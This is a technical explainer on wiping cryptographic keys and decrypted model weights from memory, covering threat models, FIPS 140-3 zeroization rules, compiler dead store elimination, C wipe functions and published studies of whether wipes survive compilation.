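# Wiping keys and decrypted data from memory in compiled programs, managed runtimes and model servers

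## What wiping a secret from memory means, and whom it guards against

Wiping a secret from memory means overwriting the bytes that hold it, usually with zeros, once the program no longer needs them. The term for this in security standards is zeroization. The secret may be a password, a cryptographic key, or decrypted data. Without a wipe, the bytes normally stay in memory until something else overwrites them. Any whole or partial copy that remains after the program has finished with the secret is residue. A memory disclosure is any event that lets someone read memory they should not be able to read.

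The FreeBSD developer Colin Percival, in *How to zero a buffer* (2014), described wiping secrets from memory as a way to limit the damage from an unrelated flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run code on the machine or read uninitialized memory over the network. *Erasing Sensitive Data*, a section of the manual for the GNU C Library (the standard C library on most Linux systems), gives the same reason: a bug may expose the key later. A program that works as intended gains nothing from a wipe and never reads the result, so a compiler may delete the write.

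### Where a program keeps its data

A processor computes on registers, a few dozen slots inside the chip that each hold 8 to 64 bytes. Most of a program's other data is in main memory, on the stack or the heap.

The stack holds the local variables of functions. Each call takes a stretch of it, and when the function returns, the program only moves a pointer back. The variables' bytes stay in memory until another call reuses that stretch and overwrites them.

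The heap holds data that has to outlive the function that created it, or that is too big for the stack. A C program requests a block with malloc() and gives it back with free(), which marks the block as available again but does not erase it. On 64-bit Linux, the GNU C Library typically writes 16 bytes of its own bookkeeping over the start of a small freed block and leaves the rest unchanged. The block still belongs to the process, and the next request for a similar size may return it with the old contents still inside.

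The operating system's kernel supplies the memory for both regions in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. It takes pages back when a process ends or returns a large block. A general-purpose kernel such as Linux fills a page with zeros before giving it to another process, so that programs cannot read what others left behind. It normally does not clear pages on release, although administrators can turn this on. A released page can therefore keep its old contents until the kernel reassigns it.

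### One key and a 16 GB file

Take a server that runs a language model with 8 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each they fill a file of 16 GB. The owner stores the file encrypted with AES-256, a standard cipher with a 32-byte key. That data key arrives "wrapped", meaning encrypted under a second key, the wrapping key. The server then starts up as follows:

1. It receives the wrapped data key and unwraps it, which yields the 32 bytes in plain form.
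2. Its cipher library expands those 32 bytes into a key schedule. AES-256 scrambles each block of data in 14 rounds and needs 15 round keys of 16 bytes, so the schedule takes up 240 bytes.
3. The library decrypts the file, often piece by piece through a staging buffer, which is memory that holds data briefly between two steps. The loader assembles the plaintext weights and copies them to the GPU, the processor that runs the model.

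Anyone who obtains the key schedule has the key, because the schedule's first 32 bytes are the key itself. The rest is derived from those bytes by a reversible rule, so any two neighbouring round keys are enough to compute all the others.

Suppose a library frees a heap block that holds only the key schedule, without wiping it. The allocator overwrites one round key with 16 bytes of bookkeeping, but the other fourteen survive, and anyone who finds them can recover the data key immediately. If the block held only the raw 32-byte key, the bookkeeping would happen to destroy half of it, and an attacker would have to search 2^128 possibilities for the missing half, which is infeasible.

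When loading ends, and if nobody has wiped anything, the key and the weights may lie in all of these places:

| What | Size | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped data key | 40 bytes or more | Network buffers and heap; useless without the wrapping key |
| Wrapping key and its schedule, if the server unwraps the data key itself | 32 + 240 bytes | Heap or stack |
| Data key in plain form | 32 bytes per copy | Output buffer of the unwrapping function, and each variable the program copied it into |
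| Key schedule | 240 bytes, or 480 if the cipher mode needs a separate one for decryption | The cipher library's working storage, usually on the heap |
| Round keys in use | Up to 240 bytes | Registers, and the stack wherever the compiler saved a register there |
| Encrypted file | 16 GB | Disk and the kernel's file cache; useless without the data key |
| Decrypted pieces of the file | From kilobytes up to 16 GB | Staging buffers, including freed ones |
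| Plaintext weights in main memory | Up to 16 GB | Heap, or pages requested directly from the kernel |
| Plaintext weights on the GPU | 16 GB | GPU memory |

In many deployments, a separate key service unwraps the data key and returns it over an encrypted connection. The wrapping key never enters the server, but the data key passes in plaintext through the server's receive buffers for that connection.

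From here on, the key and the weights need different treatment. The server needs the key only until the file is open. If loading takes two minutes and the server then runs for 30 days, a complete wipe cuts the key's time in memory from about 43,200 minutes to two. The weights must stay on the GPU for as long as the server answers requests, so during those 30 days a wipe can remove only the spare copies in main memory. The weights also take much longer to overwrite, since 16 GB fills 3,906,250 pages, while the 240-byte key schedule fits in one.

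### Who might read the memory

A wipe shortens the time that a secret spends in memory. It cannot protect the secret from anyone who reads memory during that time, because the processor needs the round keys in plain form to decrypt and the weights in plain form to run the model. The value of a wipe therefore depends on who can read memory and when.

Wiping a key helps most against an attacker who exploits **a bug in the same process**, the threat that Percival and the GNU manual describe. If a flaw lets a remote client fetch 64 KiB of the server's memory with each request, the client would need at least 244,000 replies, all from the right addresses, to steal the weights from main memory. But a single reply that happens to contain the 32-byte key would let it decrypt any copy of the 16 GB file it can get. Such copies are often easier to get because encrypted files tend to be stored with weaker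 protection. Wiping the key closes this easy route to the model even though the weights are still in memory. It achieves much less if the flaw lets the attacker run code inside the server, because the attacker can then wait for the next key to arrive or use the server's own credentials to have the data key unwrapped again.

**A later memory image.** Someone may copy a machine's whole memory for an ordinary reason, such as a snapshot of a virtual machine before maintenance, and someone else may read the copy months later. Secrets left in memory also get out through core dumps (files the system writes when a program crashes), swap (pages the kernel moves to disk when memory runs short) and logs into which a program prints its variables. A wipe that reached every copy of the secret protects fully against images taken after it, but not against earlier ones. An image of the whole machine also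 includes released pages, which ordinary processes can no longer read.

**An administrator or a hypervisor.** On an ordinary Linux server, an administrator can usually attach a debugger to any process. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a shared computer, can normally read all the memory of each one. A hostile operator with either kind of access can read the key during the two minutes it is in use, so a wipe is close to worthless against them. The model's owner needs hardware that encrypts a virtual machine's memory against its host. The wipe still has some value in a milder and probably more common case, where an intruder takes over the administrator's account weeks after the server started, because the key is no longer in memory by then, although the weights still are.

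**Someone with physical access** can cut the power, then restart the machine from another disk or move the memory chips to another computer, and read what is left. This works because the chips take seconds or minutes to lose their contents without power, and longer when cold. The thief cannot recover a key that the server overwrote an hour earlier, but can read any plaintext weights still in main memory. A device attached to the wires between processor and memory is a greater threat, because it can record the key in transit, before the server wipes it.

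### What the official rules require

In the United States, official rules for wiping keys come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under the federal standard FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). The standard binds federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information, and private organizations may adopt it. A cryptographic module is a set of hardware, software or firmware that carries out cryptographic functions inside a declared boundary; the cipher library in the example could be one. Accredited laboratories test modules at one of four security levels, and a joint programme of the American and Canadian governments validates them. NIST is phasing out the older FIPS 140-2 and set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use modules certified under it in new systems.

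FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, in the 2012 edition with corrections from 2015, and contains no zeroization text of its own. A third edition replaced that one internationally in February 2025, but NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, last updated in April 2026, still refers to the 2012 text. A companion standard covers test methods, and a series of NIST publications modifies both standards. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains that separate implementation guidance settles questions of interpretation.

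ISO/IEC (2012) defines the central term, "critical security parameter", as security-related information whose disclosure or modification can compromise the security of a module, such as a secret key or password. The new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), adds unauthorized access, use and substitution to the definition. It also classes the data an operator uses to log in as a temporary critical security parameter.

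Clause 7.9.7 of the 2012 edition obliges every module to provide a way of zeroizing its unprotected security parameters, so that nobody can retrieve or reuse them. How strict this is depends on the level:

- At level 1 the operator may do it by procedure, for instance by reformatting a disk, and wiping temporary parameters after use is only a recommendation.
- At levels 2 and 3 the module itself has to overwrite the parameters, has to clear temporary ones when it no longer needs them, and has to signal when it has finished.
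- At level 4 the erasure must also be immediate and impossible to interrupt, and it extends to encrypted parameters.

Software libraries mostly hold level 1 certificates, so a validated cipher library can meet the clause without overwriting its 240-byte key schedule when decryption ends. This is a weaker guarantee than many developers would expect from the word "validated".

The current implementation guidance, dated 20 November 2026, does not make level 1 any stricter. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists one relevant change, made in September 2025 to the guidance on how a module signals that zeroization is complete. NIST removed a passage on procedural zeroization, reasoning that this is a level 1 matter and the signalling requirement does not cover it. No later announcement changes the zeroization guidance.

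One rule on temporary values applies at every level. A module must check the integrity of its own code, and *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2020), by the testing laboratory atsec, lists zeroizing the temporary values generated by this check among the updated requirements. The rule does not cover other temporary values, such as a round key saved on the stack during decryption.

These rules cover rather little of what the model server holds in memory. The wrapped data key needs no wipe below level 4, because ISO/IEC counts a key encrypted by an approved method as protected. The plain key and its schedule fall under the rules while they are inside the cipher library. A copy of the same 32 bytes in the server's own variables is outside the module's boundary, so the library's certificate does not cover it. NIST warns that conformance is not enough to make a module secure, and leaves the remaining risk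 to the operator. The 16 GB of plaintext weights are not a security parameter, because disclosing them would not compromise the module that decrypted them. Neither standard requires wiping them, even though their disclosure could ruin the model's owner.

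## Why a compiler may delete a wipe, and the functions that forbid it

A dead store is a write whose result the program never reads. Most wipes are dead stores, so a compiler may remove them through dead store elimination, an optimization that makes programs smaller and faster.

### How a wipe becomes a dead store

The function below is a simplified version of the model server's loading step. It unwraps the data key into a local buffer and decrypts the file. Then it tries to wipe the key with `memset`, the standard C function that fills a block of memory with one value.

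```c
int load_model(const unsigned char *wrapped, struct model *m)
{
    unsigned char key[32];

    unwrap_key(wrapped, key);
    int ok = decrypt_weights(m, key);
    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);
    return ok;
}
```

With optimization turned on, a compiler handles the `memset` line roughly like this:

1. It recognizes the function. The C standard fixes what `memset` does, and GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler each have a built-in version of it, as Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, point out. The compiler therefore treats the call as 32 zero bytes written to `key`, with no other effect.
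2. It looks for later reads of `key` and finds none. The function only returns `ok`, which is a different variable.
3. It checks whether other code could still read the buffer. Both `unwrap_key` and `decrypt_weights` received its address and might have stored it. But the lifetime of `key` ends when `load_model` returns. A program that used the stored address after that would break the rules of C, and the compiler may assume that programs obey them.
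4. Since no valid read can ever reach the zeros, it drops the write.

The function then returns with the 32-byte key still on the stack. If a program wipes a heap block just before calling `free()`, the compiler can delete that wipe too, because `free()` ends the block's lifetime.

A small edit can change whether the compiler deletes the wipe. If `load_model` called a logging function from another file between the `memset` and the return, the compiler would normally have to keep the wipe, because the logging function might read the buffer through a stored address. A developer who finds the wipe in the machine code therefore cannot assume it will remain after the next change.

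The problem became widely known in 2002. During a security review at Microsoft that February and March, engineers noticed that the optimizer had removed a `memset` meant to clear a 64-byte password buffer. Michael Howard of Microsoft published the code in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work* (2002), which he posted to the security mailing list Bugtraq that November. GCC's bug tracker received a similar complaint the same year.

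### What a compiler has to preserve

The C standard describes what programs do in terms of an abstract machine, an imaginary computer that carries out every statement as written. A real compiler only has to reproduce the machine's observable behaviour. In a passage reproduced on the website Shape of Code, the 1999 edition lists this behaviour as accesses to volatile objects (variables the programmer has marked as liable to change outside the program's control), the contents of files when the program ends, and input and output on interactive devices. The compiler may optimize everything else. The list does not include bytes left in memory after a variable's lifetime, which do not exist on the abstract machine.

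*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, by D'Silva, Payer and Song, gave this problem its name. The gap arises when an optimization preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee in its source code. The compiler has no bug in such a case. Researchers have, for example, formally proved dead store elimination correct.

To find out why the proofs miss the problem, D'Silva and colleagues described compiler correctness as a game. A security analyst picks a run of the optimized program, and the compiler writer must answer with a run of the original program that looks the same to an observer. If the observer sees only the arguments and return values of functions, the compiler writer can always answer, so dead store elimination counts as correct. If the observer also sees what remains in memory, the analyst can point to the key left on the stack, and the compiler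 writer has no answer because every run of the original program overwrites that key with zeros. The proof method is the same in both games. The correctness proofs miss the leak because they use a machine model in which stack and heap contents vanish on release.

D'Silva and colleagues found that other optimizations can also make a program less secure. Inlining copies a short function into its caller, so a password buffer meant to last for one brief call is stored in the caller's stack frame and may stay there much longer. Code motion reorders statements and can load a secret before the program checks whether it has the right privileges. A guaranteed wipe at the end does not undo either effect.

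People disagree about who should fix this. Xu, Lu and colleagues write in *Silent Bugs Matter* that compiler developers expect programmers to know the language specification and its assumptions, while programmers may wrongly assume their code is secure. D'Silva and colleagues mention a bug report in which a GCC developer defended the compiler by saying that GCC 3.2 only tried to preserve the meaning that the C standard gives a program. They object that this position forces programmers to treat the compiler as an adversary and learn its internals.

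### When removing a dead store is secure

A compiler could in principle check whether removing each store would add a leak. Deng and Namjoshi worked out how hard that check would be in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*. They define a program as leaking if two runs with the same public inputs but different secret inputs produce different outputs or end with different values in the program's variables. Removing a store is secure if it adds no new leak.

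A checker can verify that a removal is *correct* by confirming that the two programs differ only in the removed stores and that each of those stores was dead. This takes polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with program size. Checking that the removal is *secure* is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every program. For programs with finitely many states the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no efficient method is known for such problems. It is still co-NP-complete if those programs have no loops.

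The proof starts with any program R that has no inputs or outputs and adds two statements at its end. The first copies a secret into a variable, and the second overwrites that variable with a constant. The overwrite is a dead store. Removing it exposes the secret if R terminates, but not otherwise, because the added statements would never run. Deciding whether the removal is secure therefore requires deciding whether R terminates, which no algorithm can do for every R.

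Deng and Namjoshi's way out is a cautious optimizer. It first runs a taint analysis, which marks every variable that may depend on a secret at each point in the program. It then removes a dead store to a variable x only if one of these conditions holds:

- Every path from the store to the end of the program assigns x again.
- x is free of secrets just before the store and also at the end of the program.
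- x is free of secrets just before the store, the program always executes the store before it ends, and no later statement can assign x.

This optimizer would keep the wipe in `load_model` because the buffer holds a secret just before the `memset` and nothing overwrites the buffer later. It also keeps some stores that it could safely drop, such as when a program reads a second password into the same variable and never uses it.

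The method prevents new leaks from dead store elimination, but Deng and Namjoshi show that converting a program to static single assignment form, a standard step in modern compilers, can also cause leaks. This form gives every assignment its own variable, so the password goes into x1 and the zero meant to erase it goes into x2, which may be stored somewhere else, leaving the password in memory. The problem mainly affects small values that fit in a register. A buffer whose address the program passes to other functions normally stays in one place.

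### How programmers keep the write

Without help from the language, programmers developed their own ways to stop the compiler from deleting a wipe. Some force the write, and others hide its purpose from the compiler. Compiler tests can show how well each method works in practice, but its guarantees depend on its mechanism.

Writing through a **volatile data pointer** forces the compiler to keep the wipe, because it must carry out every volatile read and write as written. C introduced the keyword `volatile` for hardware such as a keyboard's status register, which a program has to read afresh each time. To wipe `key`, the program points a `volatile unsigned char *` at the key's first byte and writes 32 zero bytes through it.

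For a long time the C standard did not clearly cover a loop that wipes `key` through a volatile pointer. Sebor's *volatile semantics for lvalues* (2015) showed that the text gave its guarantee to objects *declared* volatile, and `key` is an ordinary array. The committee had intended to cover volatile pointers to ordinary objects as well, and the C++ standard did so. Sebor proposed new wording, and DevClass reported that the first draft of the next edition changed the rule to match existing practice. C23, the current edition, covers the loop. Each compiler still defines what counts as an access, and Microsoft's *Qualifiers* counts any reference to a volatile-qualified type. *Erasing Sensitive Data*, in the GNU C Library's manual, still warns that some compilers ignore the qualifier on the pointer and delete the wipe. That behavior was defensible under the older text but is hard to defend under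 C23.

Declaring `key` itself volatile avoids the gap in the older text but creates worse problems. As CMU SEI's *EXP32-C. Do not access a volatile object through a nonvolatile reference* explains, accessing a volatile object through an ordinary pointer is undefined behaviour in C, so `load_model` could no longer pass the buffer to `unwrap_key`. According to the GNU manual, the compiler will also make more copies of a volatile variable than of an ordinary one.

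With a **volatile function pointer**, the program stores the address of `memset` in a volatile variable and calls the function through it. The compiler has to read the variable each time and cannot assume that it still points to `memset`. But the standard requires only the read. Yang and colleagues note that a compiler could insert a test for whether the pointer equals `memset` and delete the wipe in the branch where it does. They knew of no compiler that does this.

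A **compiler barrier** tells the compiler that something may read memory at this point, so that it has to keep earlier writes. The Linux kernel's `memzero_explicit` uses one. With its barrier macro written out, it reads:

```c
void memzero_explicit(void *s, size_t count)
{
    memset(s, 0, count);
    __asm__ __volatile__("" : : "r"(s) : "memory");
}
```

The last statement inserts an empty piece of assembly code, so it adds no instructions. `"memory"` means the compiler must assume that the assembly code may read or write memory, and `"r"(s)` passes the buffer's address to that code. Yang and colleagues found that Clang may delete a `memset` in front of a barrier that omits the address, because assembly code cannot reach a local buffer whose address it never received. The authentication system Kerberos used this weaker form.

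The remaining techniques hide the purpose of the write from the compiler. **Separate compilation** puts the wipe function in its own source file, so the compiler has to keep the call in `load_model` because it doesn't have the function's code. A **weak symbol** works within a single file. The wipe function calls `memset` and then an empty function marked as weak, which the linker may replace with another definition. The compiler has to keep the `memset` because the replacement could read the buffer. An **assembly** routine protects the wipe from the optimizer because most optimizations work on the compiler's internal representation of C code.

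Link-time optimization can undo some of this because it postpones part of the compilation until all the files are together, when the compiler can examine the whole program.

| Technique | Does the C standard guarantee the write? | Can link-time optimization defeat it in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile data pointer | Under C23, with "access" left to each compiler; not clearly before | No |
| Volatile function pointer | No, only the read of the pointer | Yes, combined with a test of the pointer's value |
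| Compiler barrier with address | No; it is an extension in GCC and Clang | No |
| Separate compilation | No | Yes |
| Weak symbol | No | Yes |
| Assembly routine | No | Only if it also optimizes assembly code |

Some developers try GCC's flag `-fno-builtin-memset`, which is meant to stop the compiler from using its built-in version of `memset`. Yang and colleagues explain that this fails when a common hardening option is turned on, because the GNU C Library's header then replaces `memset` with a checked version that calls the built-in directly.

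### The wipe functions

A wipe function packages such a technique in a library, so that the platform's developers take responsibility for it. C programs can choose among five:

| Function | Signature | Where a program finds it |
|---|---|---|
| `explicit_bzero` | `void explicit_bzero(void *block, size_t len)` | OpenBSD since 5.5, FreeBSD since 11, GNU C Library, musl |
| `explicit_memset` | `void *explicit_memset(void *b, int c, size_t len)` | NetBSD since 7.0 |
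| `memset_s` | `errno_t memset_s(void *s, rsize_t smax, int c, rsize_t n)` | Optional part of C since 2011; macOS |
| `SecureZeroMemory` | `PVOID SecureZeroMemory(PVOID ptr, SIZE_T cnt)` | Windows |
| `memset_explicit` | `void *memset_explicit(void *s, int c, size_t n)` | C23: GNU C Library 2.43, FreeBSD 15, NetBSD 11, Android |

According to the GNU manual, **explicit_bzero** always writes its zeros, even if no correct program could read them back. The manual still allows all other optimizations. For instance, the compiler may assume that the pointer is not null and remove a later null check. On OpenBSD and FreeBSD, the guarantee depends on compiling the function separately from the program that calls it. It holds because programs load the C library at run time, which keeps the function out of link-time optimization.

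**memset_s** belongs to Annex K, an optional part of the C standard, which requires the write to happen. But the function takes both the buffer's size, `smax`, and the number of bytes to set, `n`, and sets only the smaller number of bytes, so passing zero for either wipes nothing. A library that conforms to Annex K must supply all of it, and few do. *secure_clear (update to N2599)* (Ojeda, 2020) tested GCC, Clang, Microsoft's compiler and Intel's, and none declared support. Apple supplies `memset_s` on macOS without the rest of the annex.

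**SecureZeroMemory**, a Microsoft library function, relies on Microsoft's compiler never removing calls to it. According to a source comment in Libgcrypt, the cipher library of the encryption program GnuPG, the function is an inline loop of volatile byte writes. Its main drawback is that it is available only on Windows.

**memset_explicit** is the first wipe function that the C standard requires in a full C library. Ojeda, who proposed it, offered the C committee three wordings. The weakest stated the function's purpose and left it to a footnote to require that the write always happen. A stronger one made the write a "needed side effect", which the optimizer may not skip. The strongest also protected the wipe from undefined behaviour later in the program, which can otherwise allow compilers to change earlier code.

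The published text matches the weakest wording. It gives the purpose as making sensitive information "inaccessible". A footnote says the compiler is intended never to drop the write, but footnotes in ISO standards are not binding. As written, the optional `memset_s` therefore has the stronger guarantee.

Developers of LLVM's C library disagreed about what the word "inaccessible" requires when they discussed the function in *Implement `memset_explicit`*. One suggestion was to flush the processor's caches, so that the zeros reach the memory chips before anyone can cut the power and read the chips. Opponents replied that the standard does not mention caches and that existing wipe functions leave them alone. A participant who had worked on the text in the C committee answered that the committee wanted each library to be as secure as its hardware allows, but could not find a way to express this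 in terms of the abstract machine. He agreed that programmers can rely only on the quality of the particular library. The developers settled for making sure the compiler keeps the write. The GNU and Android libraries do the same, with an ordinary `memset` followed by a barrier.

All five functions share two pitfalls. The program may never reach the call, for example because of an early return or, in C++, an exception. The size passed to the function may also be wrong. If `load_model` received `key` as a parameter instead of declaring it, `sizeof key` would give the size of a pointer, usually 8 bytes, and 24 of the key's 32 bytes would stay in memory. Ojeda's planned C++ version rejects bare pointers for this reason.

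### Availability in 2026

The GNU C Library added `memset_explicit` in version 2.43, announced on 23 January (Huettel, 2026, *The GNU C Library version 2.43 is now available*). The function's Linux manual page, dated 10 August, still lists it as missing from the library (*memset_explicit(3)*, 2026), but that entry is out of date. Version 2.44 had already appeared on 25 July (Coopersmith, 2026, *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*). Fedora 44 has version 2.43 (*glibc-2.43-1.fc44*, 2026), but programs that also have to run on older Linux systems need a fallback.

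Eisentraut's *Check for memset_explicit() and explicit_memset()*, written for the database PostgreSQL, lists FreeBSD 15, NetBSD 11 and version 2.43 of the GNU C library as providing `memset_explicit()`. NetBSD's *EXPLICIT_MEMSET(3)* (2024) confirms the NetBSD entry and describes `memset_explicit()` as an alias for the system's older `explicit_memset()`. The list omits Android, although its developers wrote their version years earlier, in *Add C23's memset_explicit()* (2022).

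Windows, macOS and musl (a small C library popular in containers) are not on the list either. Musl's maintainer wrote in June 2025 that he had not yet started merging C23 functions (Felker, *c23 memset_explicit()*, 2025). Programs can use `explicit_bzero` with musl, `memset_s` on macOS and `SecureZeroMemory` on Windows.

Portable software therefore tries several functions in turn. In April 2026, the Libgcrypt developer gniibe posted a change in *libgcrypt* to try `memset_explicit` first, then `explicit_bzero`, then `explicit_memset`. Gnulib is a GNU project that fills gaps between platforms, and its *explicit_bzero* documentation also recommends `memset_explicit` for new code.

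### Copies outside the block

Each of these functions erases only the block of memory that the caller names. Ojeda's two stronger wordings came with a warning that other copies might survive, such as intermediate values and spilled registers (register values that the compiler has saved to the stack). The published footnote omits the warning, but the standard does not require such copies to be erased. Gnulib's developers call `explicit_bzero` "an approximation to what is needed", because erasing information properly requires support from below the level of C.

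If `load_model` ends with `memset_explicit(key, 0, sizeof key)`, the call sets the 32 bytes in `key` to zero, but it does not erase the key schedule inside the cipher library or any copy of the key in a network buffer.

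## Tests of whether wipes survive compilation

The rules of C let a compiler delete certain wipes. Whether it does depends on the compiler, its version and its settings, so researchers have to examine compiled programs. Yang and colleagues searched eleven real security projects for deleted wipes. *Binsec/Rel* (Daniel, Bardin and Rezk, 2022) checked what small test programs leave in memory.

### Deleted wipes in eleven security projects

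Yang and colleagues used the latest stable version of each project as of 9 October 2016. They modified the compiler Clang 3.9 to report when dead store elimination deleted a write of a constant value to a variable about to go out of scope or to a heap block that the program was about to free. They ignored a deleted write if a later write covered the same memory, because the later one clears the data anyway. After building each project with its usual optimization settings, they checked the reports by hand to find the wipes and decide whether the buffers held sensitive data.

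They also judged each project's own wipe function and called it flawed if it could fail in at least one configuration. A project with a sound function still scored "inconsistent" if its developers sometimes forgot to use it.

| Project | Deleted wipes | Of sensitive data | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 15 | 9 | Flawed | Plain `memset`, partly through a macro |
| OpenVPN | 8 | 8 | Flawed | Plain `memset` through a macro |
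| Kerberos | 10 | 2 | Flawed | Barrier without the buffer's address; plain `memset` in ten places |
| Libsodium | 0 | 0 | Flawed | Weak symbol, which link-time optimization can defeat |
| Tarsnap | 11 | 10 | Inconsistent | Plain `memset` in the code that handles key files |
| Libgcrypt | 2 | 2 | Inconsistent | Plain `memset` in two places |
| Crypto++ | 1 | 1 | Inconsistent | Plain `memset` in one place |
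| Tor | 4 | 0 | Inconsistent | Plain `memset` in four places |
| Bitcoin, OpenSSH, OpenSSL | 0 | 0 | Effective | Sound function, used throughout |

Clang deleted 51 wipes, 32 of them on sensitive data. All 51 were calls to plain `memset`, either direct or through a macro. Clang deleted no calls to purpose-built wipe functions, even in Kerberos and Libsodium, whose functions Yang and colleagues rated as flawed.

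Most developers accepted the findings. Kerberos, Libgcrypt and Crypto++ fixed the calls. OpenVPN had opened a ticket about the problem 12 days before the report arrived, and Tarsnap had already corrected its key-file code but not yet released the new version. NSS and Tor had not patched theirs when the paper appeared. None of the findings received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because an attacker would also need a separate memory disclosure bug to exploit them.

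The counts are of places in the source code, and some places matter more than others. One of the 15 in NSS is in a routine underlying the function that NSS uses throughout to free sensitive data. The modified compiler also missed wipes of small variables that Clang keeps in registers. For example, OpenSSH's SHA-1 hash code ends by setting five such variables to zero, and the compiler can remove those assignments without reporting it. A zero in the table applies only to Clang 3.9 with the project's default settings.

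### How fast the techniques are

Yang and colleagues also timed the techniques on an Intel server processor, using Clang 3.9 and GCC 6.2 at optimization level `-O2` and blocks from 4 bytes to 16 KiB. The fastest and slowest differed by an order of magnitude. On larger blocks, speed depended mainly on how many bytes each instruction writes. Applied to the 240-byte key schedule of AES-256, their figures give:

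| Technique | Bytes per write | Writes for 240 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile function pointer to the library's `memset` | 16 | 15 |
| OpenSSL's assembly routine | 8 | 30 |
| Volatile data pointer | 1 | 240 |
| OpenSSL's wipe function before version 1.0.2 | 1, plus extra arithmetic | 240 |

The old OpenSSL function filled the buffer with changing values computed from a global counter, so the compiler could not easily detect that the writes were useless. Users complained that it was slow, including Tor's developers, who filed a ticket asking for a faster replacement, and OpenSSL abandoned it. A compiler barrier adds no instructions, so a wipe that uses one should run as fast as plain `memset`. For small blocks of a fixed size, the speed ranking depends more on whether the compiler replaces the loop with straight-line code.

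The speed difference matters little for a key, because a 2.5 GHz processor making one write per clock cycle completes 240 single-byte writes in about 0.1 microseconds. It could matter for 16 GB of weights, but the benchmark cannot predict by how much, because its largest block fits in the processor's 32 KB first-level cache, whereas wiping the weights requires writing to main memory.

### How Binsec/Rel compares two runs

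A search for deleted writes cannot find a copy of the key that no wipe ever targeted. Daniel and colleagues therefore defined secret erasure by what remains in memory at the end. Take two runs, r and r′, of the same program with the same public inputs but possibly different secrets. The program erases its secrets if every such pair satisfies

path(r) = path(r′) and final(r) = final(r′)

where path is the sequence of branches taken and final lists the last value written to each address. If a program writes x to address a, y to address b and then z to address a, the final list contains z and y. The value x does not count because the program has overwritten it.

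In the `load_model` function above, suppose the data key is k in one run and k′ in the other. After a working wipe, the buffer holds zeros in both runs. If the compiler has deleted the wipe, the buffer still holds k in one and k′ in the other, so the final lists differ. They also differ if part of the key survives anywhere else the program wrote to, such as a stack slot. Under the condition on branches, any program that branches on a secret fails, even if it erases every secret.

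Binsec/Rel does not try out actual keys. It uses symbolic execution, which runs the machine code with symbols in place of input values, so that each register and memory cell holds a formula:

1. The tool gives each public input one symbol, shared by both runs, and each secret input a pair of symbols, one per run.
2. It follows the machine code and builds up formulas from these symbols. A result computed only from shared symbols remains a single formula.
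3. At the end it examines the values left in memory. A single formula cannot depend on a secret and needs no further check.
4. For a pair, it asks a constraint solver whether any inputs make the two halves differ. If so, the program has left residue, and the solver supplies the inputs as a counterexample.

No algorithm can settle such comparisons for every program, as Deng and Namjoshi proved, so Binsec/Rel follows loops only up to a limit. It can check a program completely if all its loops have a fixed maximum length, but it may miss residue in other programs.

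### What the test programs left behind

Daniel and colleagues tested 17 wipe functions with five versions of Clang, from 3.0 to 11.0.1, and five of GCC, from 5.4.0 to 10.2.0. With four optimization levels this makes 680 combinations, and builds with individual optimizations switched off bring the total to 1,156 binaries. At `-O2` and `-O3`, the levels that released software normally uses, all versions of each compiler gave the same results:

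| Wipe function | Clang | GCC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, `memset`, `bzero` | Wipe deleted | Wipe deleted |
| `memset` through a volatile function pointer | Clean | Secret data on the stack |
| Loop through a pointer to volatile data | Clean | Clean |
| `memset` on a pointer to volatile data | Wipe deleted | Wipe deleted |
| Loop or `memset`, with only the pointer itself volatile | Clean | Wipe deleted |
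| Loop through a volatile pointer to volatile data | Clean | Clean |
| `memset` on a volatile pointer to volatile data | Clean | Wipe deleted |
| Four kinds of barrier | Clean | Clean |
| Weak symbol | Clean | Clean |
| `explicit_bzero`, `memset_s` | Clean | Clean |

Nine of the 17 functions passed in every build. The failures in the middle of the table come from mistakes with `volatile` that are easy to make. Declaring `char * volatile p` makes only the pointer volatile, not the data, so GCC may delete the writes. Declaring `volatile char *p` makes the data volatile, but `memset` accepts an ordinary pointer, so passing `p` to it drops the qualifier and the programmer has to write the loop by hand instead.

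Lowering the optimization level does not reliably preserve wipes. At `-O1`, the plain loop and `memset` survived in these tests, but GCC 7.2.0 and older deleted `bzero` because they copied the wipe into the calling function, where the compiler could determine that nothing reads the buffer afterwards. *Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography* (Shivarpatna Venkatesh, Handadi and Mory, 2019) gives an example in which Clang 3.9 at `-O1` removes a line that sets a key variable to zero.

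Developers might instead switch off dead store elimination alone. In the four versions of Clang where Daniel and colleagues could do this, every test program was clean. GCC has two such optimizations, which the flags `-fno-dse` and `-fno-tree-dse` turn off, and plain `memset` survives at `-O3` only with both flags. Even then, GCC deleted the plain loop and the loop through a volatile pointer to non-volatile data, because another optimization removes useless loops. The volatile function pointer also failed.

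### Where the two studies disagree

The volatile function pointer is the clearest case. Yang and colleagues rated it "effective in practice", meaning that it worked with GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler but isn't guaranteed to. Daniel and colleagues found leftover secret data with every version of GCC they tested. Both findings can be right. The wipe did take place, but before calling `memset` through the pointer, GCC pushed the register `edx`, which still held secret data, onto the stack, and nothing cleared that stack slot afterwards. Yang and colleagues were looking for missing wipes, so they had no reason to notice the copy on the stack.

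The severity of the leak depends on what the compiler spills. `edx` holds 4 bytes, so this spill can expose at most an eighth of a 32-byte key. That leaves an attacker 2^224 possibilities for the rest, so the leak would not break AES-256 on its own. The result still raises doubts about the 2017 verdicts, because OpenSSL, OpenSSH and Bitcoin, the only three projects with the top rating, all fall back on a volatile function pointer where their preferred method is unavailable. Binsec/Rel models memory with 32-bit addresses, and 64-bit x86 processors have twice as many general-purpose registers, so spills may differ on a current server.

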